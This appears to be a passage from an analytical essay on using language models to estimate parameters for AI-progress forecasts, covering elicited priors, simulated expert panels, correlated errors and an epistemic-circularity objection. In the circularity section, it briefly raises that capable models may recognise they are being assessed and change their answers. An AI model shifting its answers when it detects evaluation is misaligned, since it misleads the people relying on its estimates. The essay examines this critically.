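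It also helps to look at who changed their mind, because an estimate that goes against its makers' expectations or interests deserves more weight than one that suits them. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic admitted that it had crossed its own safety threshold, that would be stronger evidence than a Slack poll in which its employees report a 12-fold gain.

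The questions modellers ask stakeholders also matter. Company staff can report from experience how many hours they spent coding before AI, how long their experiments wait for chips, and which projects they dropped for lack of computing power. Staff can still slant these answers, but company records can often confirm or contradict them, which is not true of an employee's opinion about σ.

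## Language models as substitute experts

Few people know enough about AI research to estimate a forecasting model's parameters, and most of those who do are busy or have a stake in the answer. Some modellers have therefore begun to ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The main attraction of using language models is that they save time and money. Murray and colleagues found that a single cyber-risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and their nine models needed thousands of estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer the questions that nine human experts had answered for one of those models, which took 11 minutes and cost $11.

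Language model estimates are also easy to revise, which helps a forecasting group that updates its model every few months and can't bring back a human panel each time. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known expert study of sea-level rise with GPT-5.1, then ran it again with observations made after the original study. The medians fell by 11% to 28%.

### Asking for a prior

The simplest method is to ask a language model for the distribution itself. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) had a model describe a suitable expert, then told it to play that expert and finish with a machine-readable distribution, such as Beta(2, 5). They compared the results with priors from six psychology researchers, who had estimated typical effect sizes and correlations in their own fields.

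The choice of language model mattered a good deal. GPT-4 centred its effect-size priors on about 0.5, and most of the other models centred theirs on 0.2 to 0.25. Asking for an expert in a different branch of psychology made no noticeable difference. For correlations, most of the models gave a "bathtub" distribution, with the probability concentrated at the ends of the range. These priors had little in common with the researchers' own. Selby and colleagues also asked the models about December weather in 25 cities. In many cases, a simple statistical model fitted to two observations would have done better than the elicited prior.

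Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, tried to make the answer depend less on the wording. They wrote a prompt in two parts, had a language model rephrase each part ten times, and combined the versions into 100 prompts. Each prompt asks for a mean mₖ and a standard deviation sₖ for every coefficient θ in a regression. The prior is then

p(θ) = Σ πₖ N(θ | mₖ, sₖ²)

where the weights πₖ add up to 1. This is a linear pool of 100 answers from the same source.

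Their most convincing test used private data, which the language models can't have seen in training. The task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With the elicited prior, the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled cases, 220 days earlier in the study than with an N(0, 1) prior.

N(0, 1) is easy to beat, though. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared elicited priors with the best classical methods. On a standard diabetes dataset with 20 training cases, the prediction error was 0.972 with N(0, 1), 0.846 with priors from Claude Opus 4.7, and 0.852 with a method that needs no expert and uses the data to decide how far to shrink the coefficients towards zero. Over four benchmarks, the elicited priors clearly beat the best classical method on one, beat it slightly on two, and did worse on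 the fourth. On 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four.

The clear success was on New York housing data from after the language model's training, so it can't have come from memorising the dataset. It did depend on general knowledge the model had learned from its training text. When Zou and Liu replaced the variables' names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude returned N(0, 1) for every coefficient.

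Much of the error arose because the language models tended to give each variable's effect on its own, while the regression required its effect with the others held fixed. A language model asked for σ in the AI Futures Model could similarly return a published estimate of a different σ.

Language models' stated uncertainty is worse than their central estimates. Zou and Liu cite a test of eleven language models whose 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, far below the 65% cited earlier for human experts. According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), larger models give more accurate answers, but extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy or calibration.

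An analyst can widen the intervals until they contain the truth often enough on questions with known answers. Zou and Liu prefer to ignore the stated uncertainty and use the data to set the width of the prior, which limits the harm from a badly placed centre. Neither approach helps much with σ, because there are no comparable questions with known answers and no informative data for it.

### Simulated panels

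Lorenz and Fritz imitate a Delphi study. They give five copies of a language model the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy produces an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy acts as mediator, summarising the answers anonymously, and the five then revise their estimates. The analyst takes the mean or median.

Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and a more detailed prompt. They had the model identify the skills a hacking task requires, make an estimate, check it for over- or underconfidence, and consider what it would mean in practice. They stopped after one round because another hadn't noticeably improved the estimates.

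They tested this panel on the ransomware model, for which they also had estimates from the nine human experts. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, expected damage would be 97% lower.

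The simulated experts also differed less from each other than the humans did, and their uncertainty didn't grow steadily as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of their estimates were incoherent, implying that criminals would benefit less from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though the prompt explained that this system could do all the easier tasks too.

One might conclude that language models are cautious about what AI can do. But when Lorenz and Fritz ran the same ransomware questions on other language models, they got a different picture. These are the final medians for the most capable hypothetical AI:

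| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | about 8,400 | about 158,000 |

Claude Opus 4.1's estimates imply about 13 times as many attacks as those of the nine human experts. Estimates from Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same company, were on the low side of the same experts' estimates. The prompts also differed, so the choice of language model may not explain the whole difference, but a modeller who had run only one of these panels would not have seen it.

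The question about ransom payments shows both the value and the danger of simulated panels. The evidence sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average among those who pay, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five personas in each panel instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The Opus panel then lost its only correct reading when the persona that had started from $550,000 saw in the mediator's summary that it was an outlier and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000.

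Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the recorded reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every persona started within 6% of $550,000. I think this is the safest use of a simulated panel. A modeller can test a questionnaire on language models for a few dollars and fix the ambiguous questions before taking up human experts' time.

### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

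Most of this evidence concerns how closely language models agree with people, but people also disagree with one another. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the higher panel, so it must have been far from the lower one.

One would also expect a language model trained on experts' writing to agree with them. The ransomware study came out after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so neither model can have copied its answers. But both were presumably trained on many of the same reports that the study's participants had read. If the common view in those reports is wrong, the experts and the models will both be wrong. Experts in 2022 badly underestimated AI progress, and a language model that perfectly reproduced their opinions would have underestimated it about as much.

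Lorenz and Fritz also tested accuracy on questions with known answers. For three hacking benchmarks, they hid one AI system's score and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other systems. Memory doesn't explain this accuracy, at least on the one benchmark old enough to be in the training data, because the two models were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall its scores with no other information.

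This is good evidence that language models can judge how a familiar AI system compares with others, but it is very little evidence about σ. The same is true of good answers to seed questions about benchmark scores. On one benchmark, the largest error was for a hidden system that was better than every system the panel had seen, and forecasting fully automated research requires extrapolating much further beyond the known cases.

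Current language models are far more capable than the ones in these tests. Even in 2024, according to research cited by Lorenz and Fritz, language models were nearly as accurate as human crowds at predicting future events. ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of people and AI systems, should show how much the models improve, though Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. I expect the newest models to do better on any question where answers can be scored, but there is no way to score an estimate of σ.

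### How many experts are ten copies?

A panel of ten looks more reliable than one expert because independent errors partly cancel out. Copies of one language model share their training, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If n experts' errors have the same variance v, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

v × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

If each expert's estimate has variance v and the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average of ten estimates has variance v × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82v. This is the variance you would get from averaging 1/0.82, or about 1.2, independent experts.

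| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average of ten | Ten experts count for | Most that any number can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10v | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.28v | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55v | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.82v | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.96v | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Zou and Liu measured these correlations for regression coefficients and found values between 0.92 and 0.99. The values were similar whether they repeated the prompt, reworded it or switched to another company's language model. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. AutoElicit's 100 prompts may therefore protect against an unlucky wording, but they don't provide 100 independent opinions.

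Human experts also read the same papers, and their errors may well correlate at 0.5. In that case ten of them are equivalent to only 1.8 independent experts, so a large human panel has less of an advantage than its size suggests. Adding one person to a simulated panel can still help more than adding any number of personas. Suppose a human expert is as accurate as one simulated expert, and the human's errors correlate at 0.3 with those of each simulated expert. Averaging that person's estimate with the mean of the ten simulated experts lowers the variance from 0.82v to 0.61v, whereas an unlimited number of extra personas would lower it only to 0.80v.

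Treating the copies as independent makes the prior too narrow. Suppose ten simulated experts each give σ a lognormal prior with a median near 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.4. A log pool with weights that add up to 1 would stay as wide as one expert's prior. But some schemes multiply the ten densities at full weight, which is correct only if the experts' errors are independent. This reduces the log standard deviation to 0.4/√10, or 0.13, and gives a 95% range for σ of 0.78 to 1.28. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the range should be 0.49 to 2.03, and the narrower range has only about a 51% chance of containing the true value.

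The spread of the answers doesn't reveal this problem, because an error that all the copies share doesn't make them differ. On the ransomware questions, personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these figures were 0.5 and 4.4, so the personas on the same language model had converged without new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between language models. This still misses errors that the language models have in common. Nobody can measure the correlation of errors about σ without knowing σ, so the modeller has to assume a value for that correlation.

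### The circularity objection

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call *epistemic circularity*. The language models supplying the estimates are built much like the systems whose effects they estimate. More capable models are also more likely to recognise when someone is assessing AI, which might change their answers.

A language model's information about AI is also out of date, because it comes from text about earlier systems. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, before most of the rise in coding uplift that forecasters now care about. The modeller can put newer evidence in the prompt, and the sea-level example suggests that this changes the estimates, but the modeller then chooses which new evidence the panel receives.

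Blinding is one remedy for bias in experts who have a stake in the forecast, but it works less well on language models. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the simulated panel lost its accuracy. Claude likewise had nothing to offer about unnamed variables. A modeller can hide the purpose of an estimate but still has to identify its subject.

The companies that make the leading language models also have an interest in what the models estimate, and they control the training that shapes those estimates. Even without any intent to deceive, training a model to sound measured about AI might be enough to shift its estimates. Comparing models from several companies is an easy check, though it can't detect a bias that all the companies share. The comparison could include two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus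 4.1 on the hacking benchmarks.

Because there are so few human experts, Jackson and colleagues don't think the objection rules out language models. They call for more validation, several methods used side by side, and panels that combine language models with human oversight. Validation is the strongest reply where it is possible, for example against unpublished uplift trials, but it is a much weaker one for σ under full automation.

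Officials may also distrust a number from an AI system, even if it is as good as a human expert's. For a parameter that determines the forecast, it seems sensible to let human experts set the prior and to publish the language models' answers separately. If the two differ, the modeller can ask the experts to consider the language models' reasons. The modeller shouldn't narrow the prior when they agree, since both may simply be relying on the same papers.
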